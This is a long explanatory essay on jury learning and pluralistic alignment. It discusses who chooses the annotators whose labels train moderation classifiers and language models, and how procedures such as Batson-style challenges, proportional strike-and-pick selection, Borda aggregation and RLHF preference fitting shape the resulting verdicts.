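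Publishing the choice of jury helps most when critics can force the deployer to respond, because disclosure alone gives users no control over that choice. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report which views a system excludes, who set the limits, and whether those limits affect some populations more than others. For high-stakes uses, it adds that the aggregation rule may need to be justified through public participation or an institution.

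Openness also puts the annotators' privacy at risk. Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers might use the system to recover private facts about them, such as their sexual orientation. The risk is greatest for members of small groups. For example, the test data included only 54 Hispanic men who identified as conservative, so someone who knew a few more facts about one of them might be able to identify him. Publishing the number of seats for each group is much safer than letting the public inspect individual jurors.

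### The comparison with a Batson challenge

Gordon and colleagues compare disputes over a published jury to a Batson challenge in American courts, where lawyers can reject some potential jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a prosecutor used this power to remove all four Black potential jurors at a Black man's trial. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not remove potential jurors because of their race, and later extended the rule to sex. A lawyer who suspects discrimination can object, the other side must offer a neutral reason, and the judge decides whether that reason is genuine.

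The comparison with a court jury is useful because it gives people a way to object to the selection of jurors as well as to the verdict. But jury learning lacks the independent judge who rules on such objections in court. If users complain to a platform about its jury, the platform normally rules on its own conduct.

The rule itself doesn't transfer either. Batson forbids lawyers to remove jurors by race, while jury learning often allots seats by race and sex. Applied literally, the rule would prohibit many of the juries that moderators designed in Gordon and colleagues' study. A suitable version would have to require a good reason, relevant to the item, for a group's share of the seats. Judging that reason is harder than checking whether a lawyer told the truth, because it requires a view about who should decide moral questions.

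Prosecutors have also found ways to evade Batson. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned in the same case that they could easily invent neutral reasons for striking jurors. A deployer who configures a jury to get a particular verdict can likewise cite any of the respectable reasons for giving religious jurors four, six or eight seats.

### Using the jury to avoid blame

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a deployer using jury learning might, deliberately or by accident, leave out a relevant group or select racist jurors, and that racist jurors would produce a racist model. They also doubt that the method will greatly change who holds power over online platforms, but they expect it to make explicit the decisions about whose views count.

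*Jury Learning* warns that platforms could use juries to avoid taking a position on difficult questions and to escape blame for removing or keeping posts. It insists that an organisation remains responsible for its classifier's decisions. The deployer's control of the seats is one good reason for this. Another is that the jurors can't take responsibility themselves, because they never saw the post and may not know that anyone is using their old labels.

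Before jury learning existed, Baum noticed a similar temptation among AI designers. Some may want a system to follow society's views so that they don't have to think about ethics themselves. He argues that they still make moral decisions when they choose whose views to include and how to combine them.

A deployer can easily take too much authority and avoid responsibility at the same time. It can allocate the jury's seats to get the verdict it wants, then tell an angry user that the jury decided.

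### Whether people accept decisions by juries

A deployer might argue that its authority comes from public acceptance. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, distinguish this perceived legitimacy from normative legitimacy, which requires an actual justification. They measured perceived legitimacy in an experiment with 93 American Facebook users.

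Each participant saw four decisions about real posts, nearly all chosen because they had strongly divided people in an earlier survey. The researchers decided at random whether a post stayed up or came down. They attributed each decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants answered five questions about each decision, such as whether the process was trustworthy and whether it was fair. Their answers were added up to give a score from 5 to 25.

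Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms, although the team had predicted that juries would score highest. Juries and algorithms scored about the same. When participants compared the processes directly, 51% chose the algorithm as the most impartial and 18% chose the jury.

Agreement with the decision affected the score more than the process did. Each additional point of agreement raised the score by about 1.9, more than the difference between an expert panel and a jury. The posts were unusually divisive, so the process might matter more for ordinary ones.

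*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey experiment, which asked a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans about decisions on whether online content was harmfully misleading. Participants again considered experts more legitimate than ordinary people or an algorithm. But juries of ordinary people gained legitimacy when they were larger, were politically balanced or representative of the country, knew more about the news, and discussed the content. Participants considered juries with the best combination of these features about as legitimate as experts.

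A deployer can give a predicted jury some of these features, such as size and political balance, but predicted jurors cannot discuss anything. Both experiments also described juries of real people, whereas users may see a set of predictions as just another algorithm. Gordon and colleagues asked their moderators, and ordinary platform users in a separate study, how legitimate they found jury learning compared with a standard algorithm, but they leave the results to a supplement. The moderators answered just after designing a jury themselves, so their ratings are a poor guide to how people would feel about a jury a company had configured for them.

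Even strong public approval would not establish a deployer's moral authority. If people judge a process mainly by whether they like its decisions, a deployer can make the process seem more legitimate by choosing a jury that gives popular verdicts. A minority that always lost would still have just as much reason to object.

### Who chooses the people who choose

A deployer that lacks the standing to choose a jury could ask a panel of users to do it. But someone has to choose the panel, and someone else has to choose that person, so even a procedure meant to avoid imposing anyone's values starts with rules that somebody imposed. Baum describes the same problem in democracies as who gets to vote on who gets to vote, and cites Prasad's name for it from an earlier paper, the "democratic imposition problem". In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first gained the vote because men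 voted to give it to them.

An AI "constitution" is a list of moral principles that developers train a model to follow. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern and Micha, 2026) argues that writing one doesn't avoid moral disagreement, because people also disagree about the principles. Someone must still combine their preferences, and someone must use discretion when two principles conflict.

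If this regress made every procedure illegitimate, no government could be legitimate, because no electorate voted itself into existence. More plausibly, a procedure with an imperfect beginning can gain legitimacy if people can correct it. Male electorates eventually admitted women, for example, but correction can be very slow, and American women had no constitutional guarantee of the vote until 1920. Correction also requires those in charge to accept the result, so a panel that a company can dismiss at any time does not meet this standard.

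Another way to stop the regress is to give a moral reason instead of holding another vote. Women were entitled to vote because the law bound them as much as it bound men, and this was true before any man agreed. Baum argues that a standard for telling good manipulation of a system from bad can't come from society's combined values, since manipulation changes those values. The standard has to come from elsewhere in ethics, much as a moral floor does. A deployer who gives terminally ill people seats because the verdict could affect them relies on its own moral judgment, but it can state and defend that judgment.

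*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible starting point by defining legitimate stakeholders as groups whose welfare, rights, institutional role, expert authority or duties a decision materially affects. This definition would include patients and doctors on a jury about assisted dying, but it doesn't determine how many seats each should have. People also disagree about who is affected. Some disabled people fear that legal assisted dying would put pressure on them even if they never asked for it, while a supporter might say it affects only those who choose it.

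For many items, though, nobody has to settle who should choose the jury. Suppose reasonable people disagree about how many of the twelve seats religious annotators should have, with answers ranging from four to eight. If 90% of religious annotators and 70% of the others condemn an act, the expected vote for "wrong" is between 9.2 and 10, so all these juries reach the same verdict. On assisted dying, it is between 5 and 7, and the verdict depends on who chose the seats. A deployer could calculate this range for every item and send items to human reviewers when the range includes both verdicts. Someone would still have to decide which juries count as reasonable, but people who can't agree on an exact number of seats may still agree on a range.

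## Who should fill the seats, and by what procedure

To agree on a range of reasonable juries, people need some idea of what entitles anyone to a seat. The 16 moderators whose juries Gordon and colleagues analysed gave several reasons for increasing or reducing a group's say. Seven mentioned the group's experience or knowledge of the issue, six its past harm or marginalisation, and four that the sample comments attacked it. Three considered what the group was likely to find toxic, which comes close to choosing jurors for their verdicts. The form let the moderators act on these reasons only through jurors' race, gender and political affiliation.

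### What a demographic seat adds

Giving a seat to a demographic group changes the expected vote only to the extent that the group differs, on average, from whoever would otherwise have the seat. If a share *a* of one group and a share *b* of another would answer "wrong", moving a seat from the first group to the second adds *b* − *a* expected votes for "wrong". For religion and assisted dying in the invented pool, that is half a vote. The gap Gallup found between weekly and infrequent churchgoers would give 0.38 of a vote.

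Most gaps between groups are probably smaller. Suppose that 55% of women and 45% of men think eating meat is wrong. The female and male majorities are on opposite sides, but someone who guessed people's views from their gender would be right only 55% of the time. A deployer who treated a woman's seat as a vote against meat would be committing the ecological fallacy, which is reading a group's overall pattern into its individual members. Moving a seat from a man to a woman adds only a tenth of a vote for "wrong" on average. A jury of twelve randomly chosen women would have a majority for "wrong" only 53% of the time, a tie 21% of the time, and a majority for "acceptable" 26% of the time.

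Gordon and colleagues had this fallacy in mind when they chose to model individuals instead of a typical member of each group. They admit that reducing a jury to a single verdict can still encourage it, so their interface shows where each juror stands among the other members of her group. A deployer who announces that "women found this wrong" commits the fallacy no matter how good the model is.

### Whether demographic traits predict individual answers

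Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing annotators' demographic groups improves predictions of their ratings. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people, from the same collection as the jury learning experiments. They started with a model that had a separate head for each annotator and added a layer for each group, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, between the shared encoder and the heads. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups at random.

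The real groups did no better than the shuffled ones. For women, the F1 score was between 62.2 and 62.4 whether the model used no groups, real groups or shuffled groups, and no difference for any group was statistically significant. This is an early result, and every version of the model was also trained on each person's own labels, so group membership might still help predict the labels of someone who has labelled nothing.

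For *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3 on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment by 2,614 Americans. The model read each text together with the annotator's age, gender, race and education. These traits slightly improved predictions for annotators whose labels it had seen in training, but the annotator's ID number improved them much more. For new annotators, the traits made almost no difference.

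The small gain for annotators seen in training came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. The model made no consistent gains for people with common combinations. An unusual profile let the model identify an individual whose labels it had been trained on, so the gain had little to do with annotators' groups.

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) reported a more favorable result on the toxicity data. Its model was given a short description of each annotator before the comment. The average error was 0.88 points with the comment alone, 0.79 with demographic traits added, and 0.69 with both those traits and answers to a survey about online experiences and opinions. Adding only ID numbers to the comment raised the error to 0.92.

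Orlikowski and colleagues leave the conflict to future research, but the name-tag effect may explain part of it. Fewer than 9% of the combinations of traits and survey answers in the 2023 data belonged to more than one annotator. Fleisig and colleagues also split the data by comment, so most annotators probably appeared in both training and testing. A full description could therefore identify a person, and a language model can use words more easily than a number. Consistent with this, a model whose only information about the annotator was race had an error of 0.88, no better than one given the comment alone.

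All these experiments concern how people perceive a text, not whether they think an act is wrong, and the 2025 study included neither religion nor politics. The Reddit verdicts studied by Henderson and colleagues are closer to moral judgment. Henderson and colleagues sorted commenters' remarks about themselves into four kinds. Demographic remarks raised the F1 score from 56.0 to 58.6 and statements of attitude raised it to 57.4, while remarks about experiences and relationships made almost no difference. Using the commenter's comments most similar to the dilemma raised the score more than any of the four kinds, whether or not those comments contained a personal detail.

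A deployer should check how much a group's views on the question differ from other people's before using its seats to represent a moral view. On assisted dying, the gap between religious and nonreligious people is large enough to matter. Demographic seats can also serve other purposes, for example including a group that the platform has ignored before, which doesn't require the group's members to agree with each other.

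### Seats for a moral outlook

A more direct way to represent moral views is to ask people about them. A deployer could ask annotators whether it is always wrong to deliberately end an innocent life, then reserve seats for those who say yes and those who say no. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research on sexism in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographic traits.

Allotting these seats comes very close to deciding the verdict. If 95% of the people who answer yes and 5% of the others would condemn assisted dying, moving one seat between the groups changes the expected number of votes to condemn by 0.9. A wider gap makes a seat a more reliable stand-in for a view, but it also gives more control to whoever allots the seats. A broader question, such as how much someone values loyalty, gives the deployer less control but is less useful for predicting votes. Annotators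 who know what the questionnaire is for have a reason to answer it strategically.

### Seats for the people affected

Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of the group a hateful comment targets are usually well placed to judge it, because they bear the harm and are likely to know most about it. Young similarly argues, on practical grounds, in *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People* that affected communities can direct developers to problems that arise in practice.

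The system in *When the Majority is Wrong* finds the affected group automatically. One model predicts which groups a comment targets, and another predicts how annotators from those groups would rate it. The error in predicting the target group's average rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. Automation also means the deployer doesn't choose the group, so she can't misidentify the target or pick jurors who share her own biases. But the first model is often wrong. On 100 comments the team checked by hand, it identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least a partial match 81% of the time.

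Assisted dying has no target in this sense, and people disagree about whom it affects. Oregon allows it only for terminally ill adults who are likely to die within six months. Since 2021 Canada has also allowed it for some people with a serious illness or disability who are not close to death. Two disabled Quebeckers, Jean Truchon and Nicole Gladu, won the 2019 court case that led to this change. In 2024 several disability organisations went to court to have the change reversed, so both sides could claim a seat reserved for a disabled person.

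Patients aren't the only people affected. Doctors and nurses have to take part or refuse, and relatives have to live with the outcome. Some believers hold that a society that permits such deaths wrongs everyone in it. Whether they have a stake or merely disapprove of other people's choices depends partly on the moral view the jury is meant to judge. The principle that affected people should have a say can rule out a jury without patients, but there is no neutral way to decide from it who else belongs.

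### Seats for experts

Expertise helps most when a verdict depends on facts that other jurors don't know. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on gang-related tweets in which people familiar with a community's language made better-informed judgments than annotators without that background.

A palliative-care doctor knows how well drugs control pain and how reliable a prognosis is. That knowledge doesn't make her better than her patient at judging whether it is morally acceptable for a doctor to help someone die. If she gets a vote because of her medical knowledge, her moral opinion gains weight that the knowledge doesn't justify. With real jurors, a deployer can avoid this by having experts inform the jury but not vote.

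### What each procedure leaves to the deployer

A deployer can let others decide how many seats each group gets and which people fill them, but every procedure leaves it some control.

| Procedure | Who fills the seats | What the deployer usually still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the public | Chance | Which population to draw from |
| Negotiation | The invited stakeholders | Whom to invite, and what happens if they disagree |
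| Strikes and picks | Two opposed parties | The panel, and who counts as a party |
| Community vote | The members | Who may vote, and on which options |
| Individual choice | Each user | The available jurors and the default jury |

Random selection is the best protection against choosing jurors for their verdicts. Citizens' assemblies use it to choose ordinary people, who then hear evidence and discuss a policy. A working paper from Harvard's Belfer Center proposes similar "platform assemblies" for online companies.

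Small random juries vary a lot, however. If a third of the public is religious, a jury of twelve will have two or fewer religious members 18% of the time and seven or more 7% of the time. Jury learning reduces this variation by drawing many predicted juries, but repeated random draws don't correct a skewed pool.

### Stakeholders who build their own models

Gordon and colleagues note that the parties in American courts argue over who sits on the jury, and suggest that jury learning might sometimes need a similar process. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier, partial example. The researchers spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that feed people. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations.

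Staff, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and donors built 23 models of how they would choose between recipients. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs. From these choices, a model learned how much weight the person gave to factors such as travel time and local poverty. It then added up the weighted factors to score each recipient. Most participants also wrote their own scoring rules, and 15 of them then chose whether the learned model or the written rule represented them better.

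For each new donation, every model ranks all eligible recipients, and the system combines the rankings using the Borda rule. With *m* options, first place earns *m* − 1 points, second place *m* − 2, and last place none. If one model ranks three recipients A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then A gets 2 points, B gets 3 and C gets 1, so B wins.

The participants also discussed how much each group's votes should count, and all but one wanted the weights to differ by role. The average of their proposals gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15% of the votes, while each of the six donors had less than 2%.

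Lee and colleagues tested the system on records of 1,760 past donations. Inequality fell from 68 to 42 on the Gini index, where 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means one gets them all. The median distance also fell, from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These results are simulated and don't show how the charity's partners would have responded to the new choices.

The charity gave up sole control over the weights but kept a good deal of influence. It recruited participants through its own contact list, its staff had the most votes, and a dispatcher makes the final choice from twelve recommendations. The people who eat the food had the most at stake but had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues give a practical explanation, which is that these clients seldom knew how the donations reached them and the charity had no contact details for them, so workers at the recipient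 organisations represented their interests.

*WeBuildAI* has influenced later proposals. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar vote among AI models contributed by different groups, although its own systems were assembled and run centrally.

A larger community could vote on how to allocate the seats. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method for public budgets in which a citizens' committee defines the areas that matter, such as the environment. Participants then vote online on how much of the budget should follow individual votes and how much weight each area should get. A platform could hold a similar vote on how many jury seats each group gets. But if members decide by simple majority, the larger group can restore majority rule by giving itself most of the seats.

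### Juries chosen by opposed parties

In most American courts, lawyers strike potential jurors, but some legal scholars would let each side pick jurors instead. *Selecting Proportional Juries* (Takatsuji, 2026) shows that neither method generally protects both sides, but a suitable mixture of the two does.

Suppose two sides choose twelve jurors from a panel of 12 religious and 24 non-religious people. One side wants religious jurors and the other wants non-religious ones. A proportional jury would have four religious and eight non-religious members. If the sides can only strike people, each strikes twelve, and the side that wants non-religious jurors can remove every religious person. If they can only pick jurors, each picks six, and the side that wants religious jurors can seat six religious people, leaving the non-religious group with six seats instead of eight.

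For Takatsuji, a method is proportional if each side can guarantee any group it favors at least this many seats:

jury size × group's size / panel size, rounded down

He proves that a mixture of strikes and picks achieves this if neither kind of move gets too far ahead of the other. Let *P* be the size of the panel and *J* the size of the jury. At every step, let *a* be the number of picks one side has had so far and *b* the number of strikes the other side has had. The condition is

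(*P* − *J*)*a*/*J* − *P*/*J* < *b* < (*P* − *J*)*a*/*J* + *P*/*J*

and it must hold in both directions. With a panel of 36 and a jury of twelve, it becomes 2*a* − 3 < *b* < 2*a* + 3.

One schedule that meets the condition has six rounds. In each round, the sides alternate strikes until each has struck two people, and then each side picks one person. The religious side strikes two non-religious people and picks a religious one, while the other side does the reverse. After four rounds, four religious people have seats and the other side has struck eight, so none are left on the panel. The last four picks all go to non-religious people, who finish with eight seats.

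Each side can secure its share whatever the other side does, and a side that ranks people on several levels gets a similar guarantee. But the shares are proportional to the panel, so a skewed panel produces a skewed jury. Because shares are rounded down, a group with only two of the 36 people has no guaranteed seat. The method is for two parties, and Takatsuji discusses impossibility results for more than two. The divisions over assisted dying among patients, doctors, disabled people and churches are more complicated than a two-party split.

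If both sides know how each juror would vote, proportional selection produces the same verdict as a majority vote of the panel. Both sides would choose jurors by their predicted votes and ignore religion. With the usual shares, 15 of the 36 panel members would answer "wrong" and 21 "acceptable", so one side can guarantee five jury seats for "wrong" and the other seven for "acceptable", the same 7 to 5 split as in the panel. The procedure prevents the deployer from picking panel members to get the verdict it wants. It also prevents either side from removing a minority from the jury, but the majority can still outvote that minority every time.

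*Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different procedure, inspired by how two people can share a cake fairly if one cuts and the other chooses. One side divides the candidates into as many sets as there are seats, and the other side picks one person from each set.

For example, suppose nine people are ranked by how likely they are to condemn assisted dying, from 1 (least likely) to 9 (most likely). To fill three seats, the rules call for one set of two people and two sets of three, with one person left over. The side that wants to condemn makes the sets. It knows that its opponent will take the lowest-numbered person from each, so its best division is 9 and 8, then 7, 6 and 5, then 4, 3 and 2. The opponent takes 8, 5 and 2, the middle members of the top, middle and bottom thirds. The jury would be the same if the sides swapped roles.

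Cohen and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the most representative sample possible by three standard measures of distance between a sample and a population. It does better than random selection and the usual system of strikes. The main result assumes that the two sides want opposite things and that both know how the candidates rank, though the organiser doesn't need to know the ranking.

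That last feature matters less in jury learning, because the deployer already has a predicted answer for everyone and could calculate the middle of each third itself. The procedure would still be useful if the two sides distrusted the deployer's model and had their own information about the jurors.

### Letting each user choose

If every user picks a jury for her own feed, the deployer no longer decides which moral view filters it. The Belfer Center paper objects that individual choice can't solve the collective problems that sensational and divisive content may cause, and could make them worse.

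A deployer could also withdraw the choice. To prevent this, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (*Rules Before Oracles*, 2026) favor a system in which each participant's own computer stores the relevant data and applies the published rule, so that no central operator can withdraw the choice.

### What real jurors can do

A digital jury is a panel of real users who decide moderation cases. *Digital Jurors Social Media Communal Content Moderation as Civic Participation* (2025) studies the juries on two large Chinese platforms, Douyin and Sina Weibo, where users vote without seeing one another's votes. In other designs, jurors discuss a case before voting. A platform must also choose whether the jury's decision is binding or advisory.

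A predicted jury most closely resembles a blind vote, because everyone answers alone. Discussion can change the answers. Syed and colleagues summarise research on deliberative polls, which survey people before and after they hear balanced arguments. In this research, opinions after discussion differ systematically from first reactions, and they shift most among people who knew least at the start. An annotator model trained on quick labels predicts something closer to the first reactions.

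Discussion has drawbacks too. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, note that earlier research suggests a few early remarks may sway a group, so that similar cases end in different verdicts. Syed and colleagues warn that when there are too many arguments for anyone to read, whoever selects the ones people see gains much of the power over the result. A deployer that replaces predictions with discussion therefore also has to justify how it runs the discussion.

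The food charity's participants changed their minds by examining their own models, without any jury discussion. One volunteer had sometimes favored large organisations and sometimes small ones, but while writing down a rule she decided that size shouldn't matter. Thirteen participants answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update their models. A man from one of the recipient organisations rejected his learned model, although it matched 90% of his choices, and kept his own rule, which matched only 76%. He believed that a policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case reactions. A jury learning system would have used the more accurate predictions without giving him an opportunity to object.

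People can also refuse to serve. A patient might decline to vote on whether another patient may die, or a doctor might think that no online platform should put the question to a jury. *Power to the People?* (2022) notes that abstaining can be a form of participation. A predicted juror, however, always produces an answer. Letting annotators skip items during labelling would record some reluctance, but the deployer still would not know who objects to being a juror.

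### Consent and privacy

The consent form for the University of Washington's *Digital Juries Research Study* explains the purpose of the research and asks people whether they agree to take part. Annotators typically agree only to a labelling job, but a jury learning system may use their answers years later and for an organisation they would not want to help.

The Reddit commenters in Henderson and colleagues' study had not taken a labelling job when they gave their verdicts. Another 3.6 million of their comments served as background information for predicting those verdicts. These data are suitable for studying how moral judgments vary, but they are a poor basis for a working jury because nobody asked the commenters to serve as jurors.

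Gordon and colleagues recommend telling future annotators that others might be able to recover their private traits from the system. Proper consent would also require telling them that a model will answer in their place, what kinds of decisions it will affect, and how they can withdraw. Withdrawal after training is only partial. A deployer can delete an annotator's embedding and stop drawing her for juries, but the shared parts of the model will still reflect her labels until the developer retrains it without them.

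Developers can at least collect fewer personal details. Fleisig and colleagues found that an annotator's race, the social media she used and whether she thought toxic posts were a problem predicted her ratings about as well as her full demographic profile did, with an error of 0.79 in both cases. Their most accurate model needed many more answers, though, and each annotator's set of answers was nearly unique, so leaving out ID numbers gives little protection. If personal traits improve predictions mainly by singling people out, as Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest, then predicting jurors' ratings more accurately will also make the jurors easier to identify.

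Fleisig and colleagues warn that predicted opinions must not replace a diverse group of real annotators, since that would be tokenism. They recommend using predictions to find comments on which the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority, then collecting more answers from that group or letting its members decide. This costs more than prediction alone, so a platform could afford it for only some items. It would also let the people consulted read the case and decline to judge it.

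## The same choice in training language models

A comment filter picks from a fixed list of labels, but a chatbot writes its own answers, so developers usually train it on comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices, the model learns which answers people like. Someone still has to decide whose choices count, and a chatbot's users seldom learn who the annotators were.

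### From comparisons to a reward score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers answer *A* to answer *B*:

P(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))))

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula.

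Suppose the twelve annotators compare an answer that calls assisted dying acceptable with one that calls it wrong, and prefer "acceptable" by 7 to 5. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is log(7/5), or 0.34, which gives "acceptable" a 7/12 probability of being preferred. The gap would be log 3, or 1.10, if fitted only to the eight non-religious annotators, who split 6 to 2, and −1.10 if fitted only to the four religious annotators, who split 1 to 3. The two groups' preferences are opposite and equally strong, but the shared score is slightly higher for the answer the larger group prefers.

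Disagreement can disappear before this step. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that comparison datasets typically keep only the majority's choice, as aggregated labels do.

It can also disappear afterwards, when the language model learns to seek high scores. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength *β*, for moving away from the original model. In theory, the best the model can do is to give each answer a probability proportional to

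original probability × exp(*r*/*β*)

If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the odds of "acceptable" become (7/5) raised to the power 1/*β*. With *β* = 1 the model outputs "acceptable" 58% of the time, but with *β* = 0.1 it does so 97% of the time, so this stage of training nearly erases a split that the reward model represented correctly.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* reports a similar narrowing in real models, though they are now old. It measures the distance between the models' answers to international survey questions and Americans' answers, where zero means the two spreads of opinion match. The distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for a version of Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma after the models were trained to follow instructions and human preferences.

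### Why the top score may not go to the majority's favorite

With three or more possible answers, a reward model doesn't always give its highest score to the one that most annotators like best. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the effect of "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. They proved that the model then ranks answers by their Borda count, the rule the food charity used to combine rankings. Here an answer's Borda count is the average probability that annotators prefer it to another answer.

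The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up. It also assumes a reward model that can assign any score, with a penalty on large scores. Real training meets these conditions only roughly.

Adding a balanced answer to the example shows the effect. Seven annotators rank "acceptable" first, the balanced answer second and "wrong" third. The other five rank the balanced answer first, "wrong" second and "acceptable" third.

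| Answer | Comparisons won | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 7 + 7 of 24 | 0.58 |
| Balanced | 5 + 12 of 24 | 0.71 |
| Wrong | 5 + 0 of 24 | 0.21 |

The balanced answer gets the highest score, although a majority prefers "acceptable" to either alternative. If "wrong" had not been a candidate, "acceptable" would have beaten the balanced answer by 7 to 5. The developer therefore influences the result by choosing both the annotators and the answers they compare.

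Annotators can also influence the outcome by misreporting their preferences. If the seven pretended to like the balanced answer least, its count would fall to 0.42 and their favorite would win.

A Borda count also doesn't measure how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of them well off, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to leave the grants out. This saves most users a little reading but may cost poorer students money they need for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, since a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much.

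They propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives every answer a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and the probability that an annotator prefers *A* to *B* is

Φ((*μ*(*A*) − *μ*(*B*)) / √(*σ*(*A*)² + *σ*(*B*)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large *σ* warns that people's opinion of the answer depends on something the model cannot see.

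The team tested this on comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had picked the more helpful answer in one part of the data and the less harmful answer in the other, but the model's training data did not show which criterion they had used. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% when it trained on the harmlessness data alone, and 53% when it trained on the mixture, so the method detected the hidden difference.

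The team then ranked answers by the first percentile of each answer's score distribution, which is close to its worst score. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. The best cautious version did so 13% of the time and was nearly as good at identifying helpful answers (66% against 68%).

When people disagree morally, a distribution of scores, like a soft label, would not show who is on each side. Ranking answers by their worst score also gives a near-veto to any group that strongly dislikes an answer, whether its members are victims of racism or racists. The experiment mixed two sets of instructions, so it is not direct evidence about people with different moral views.

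### How raters and merging rules change the trained model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how such choices affect a finished language model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. About 85% of the time, people who rated the same answer disagreed.

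The team used DPO to train seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then scored the toxicity of the models' outputs.

| Treatment of disagreement | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use the first rater only | 0.146 |
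| Keep only unanimous items | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But the five versions also differ in size, and keeping only unanimous items discards most of the data. Averaging is a better comparison for majority voting, because both are meant to produce one label per answer. Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, which suggests that preserving degrees of toxicity may have mattered more than preserving each person's dissent.

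The choice of raters had smaller effects. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by a further 0.035. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White people's than with Black people's. A single automatic judge scored all these models, so the results show that the choice of raters changes a model's behavior, but they don't show that dissenters would find their own views in it. Each model, including the one trained on every rating, also serves everyone in the same way.

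In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what is lost when only one answer can win. Twenty Malaysians judged chatbot answers to prompts about local issues and could accept as many answers as they liked. Each of the 107 prompts had three answers and three judges. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the support of two or more judges. For example, 1957 and 1963 are both defensible answers to when Malaysia became independent, because Malaya gained independence in 1957 and formed Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore in 1963.

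The 79% is less informative than it seems, because judges who accepted answers at random at the overall rate of 65% would still have given two answers majority support on about 80% of prompts. The judges' written reasons are better evidence that some of them approached a question from different cultural standpoints. Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model. A real one would give a popular second answer a high score, although later training could still push the language model towards the winning answer.

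### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* distinguishes three ways in which a language model can reflect disagreement:

| Kind | What the model does | Example on assisted dying |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the whole range of reasonable answers | Sets out the cases for and against |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective that someone specifies | Follows Catholic teaching when a hospital asks for it |
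| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Says "acceptable" 58% of the time and "wrong" 42% |

Distributional pluralism corresponds to soft labels, because both aim to match a population's split. With both, a model can match the overall split while getting each group's views wrong. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reversed the two groups' views would still match the overall 50-50 split.

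Jury learning is closest to steerable pluralism, because the deployer specifies a perspective by choosing who is on the jury. The match isn't exact, since a jury can combine several perspectives into one verdict.

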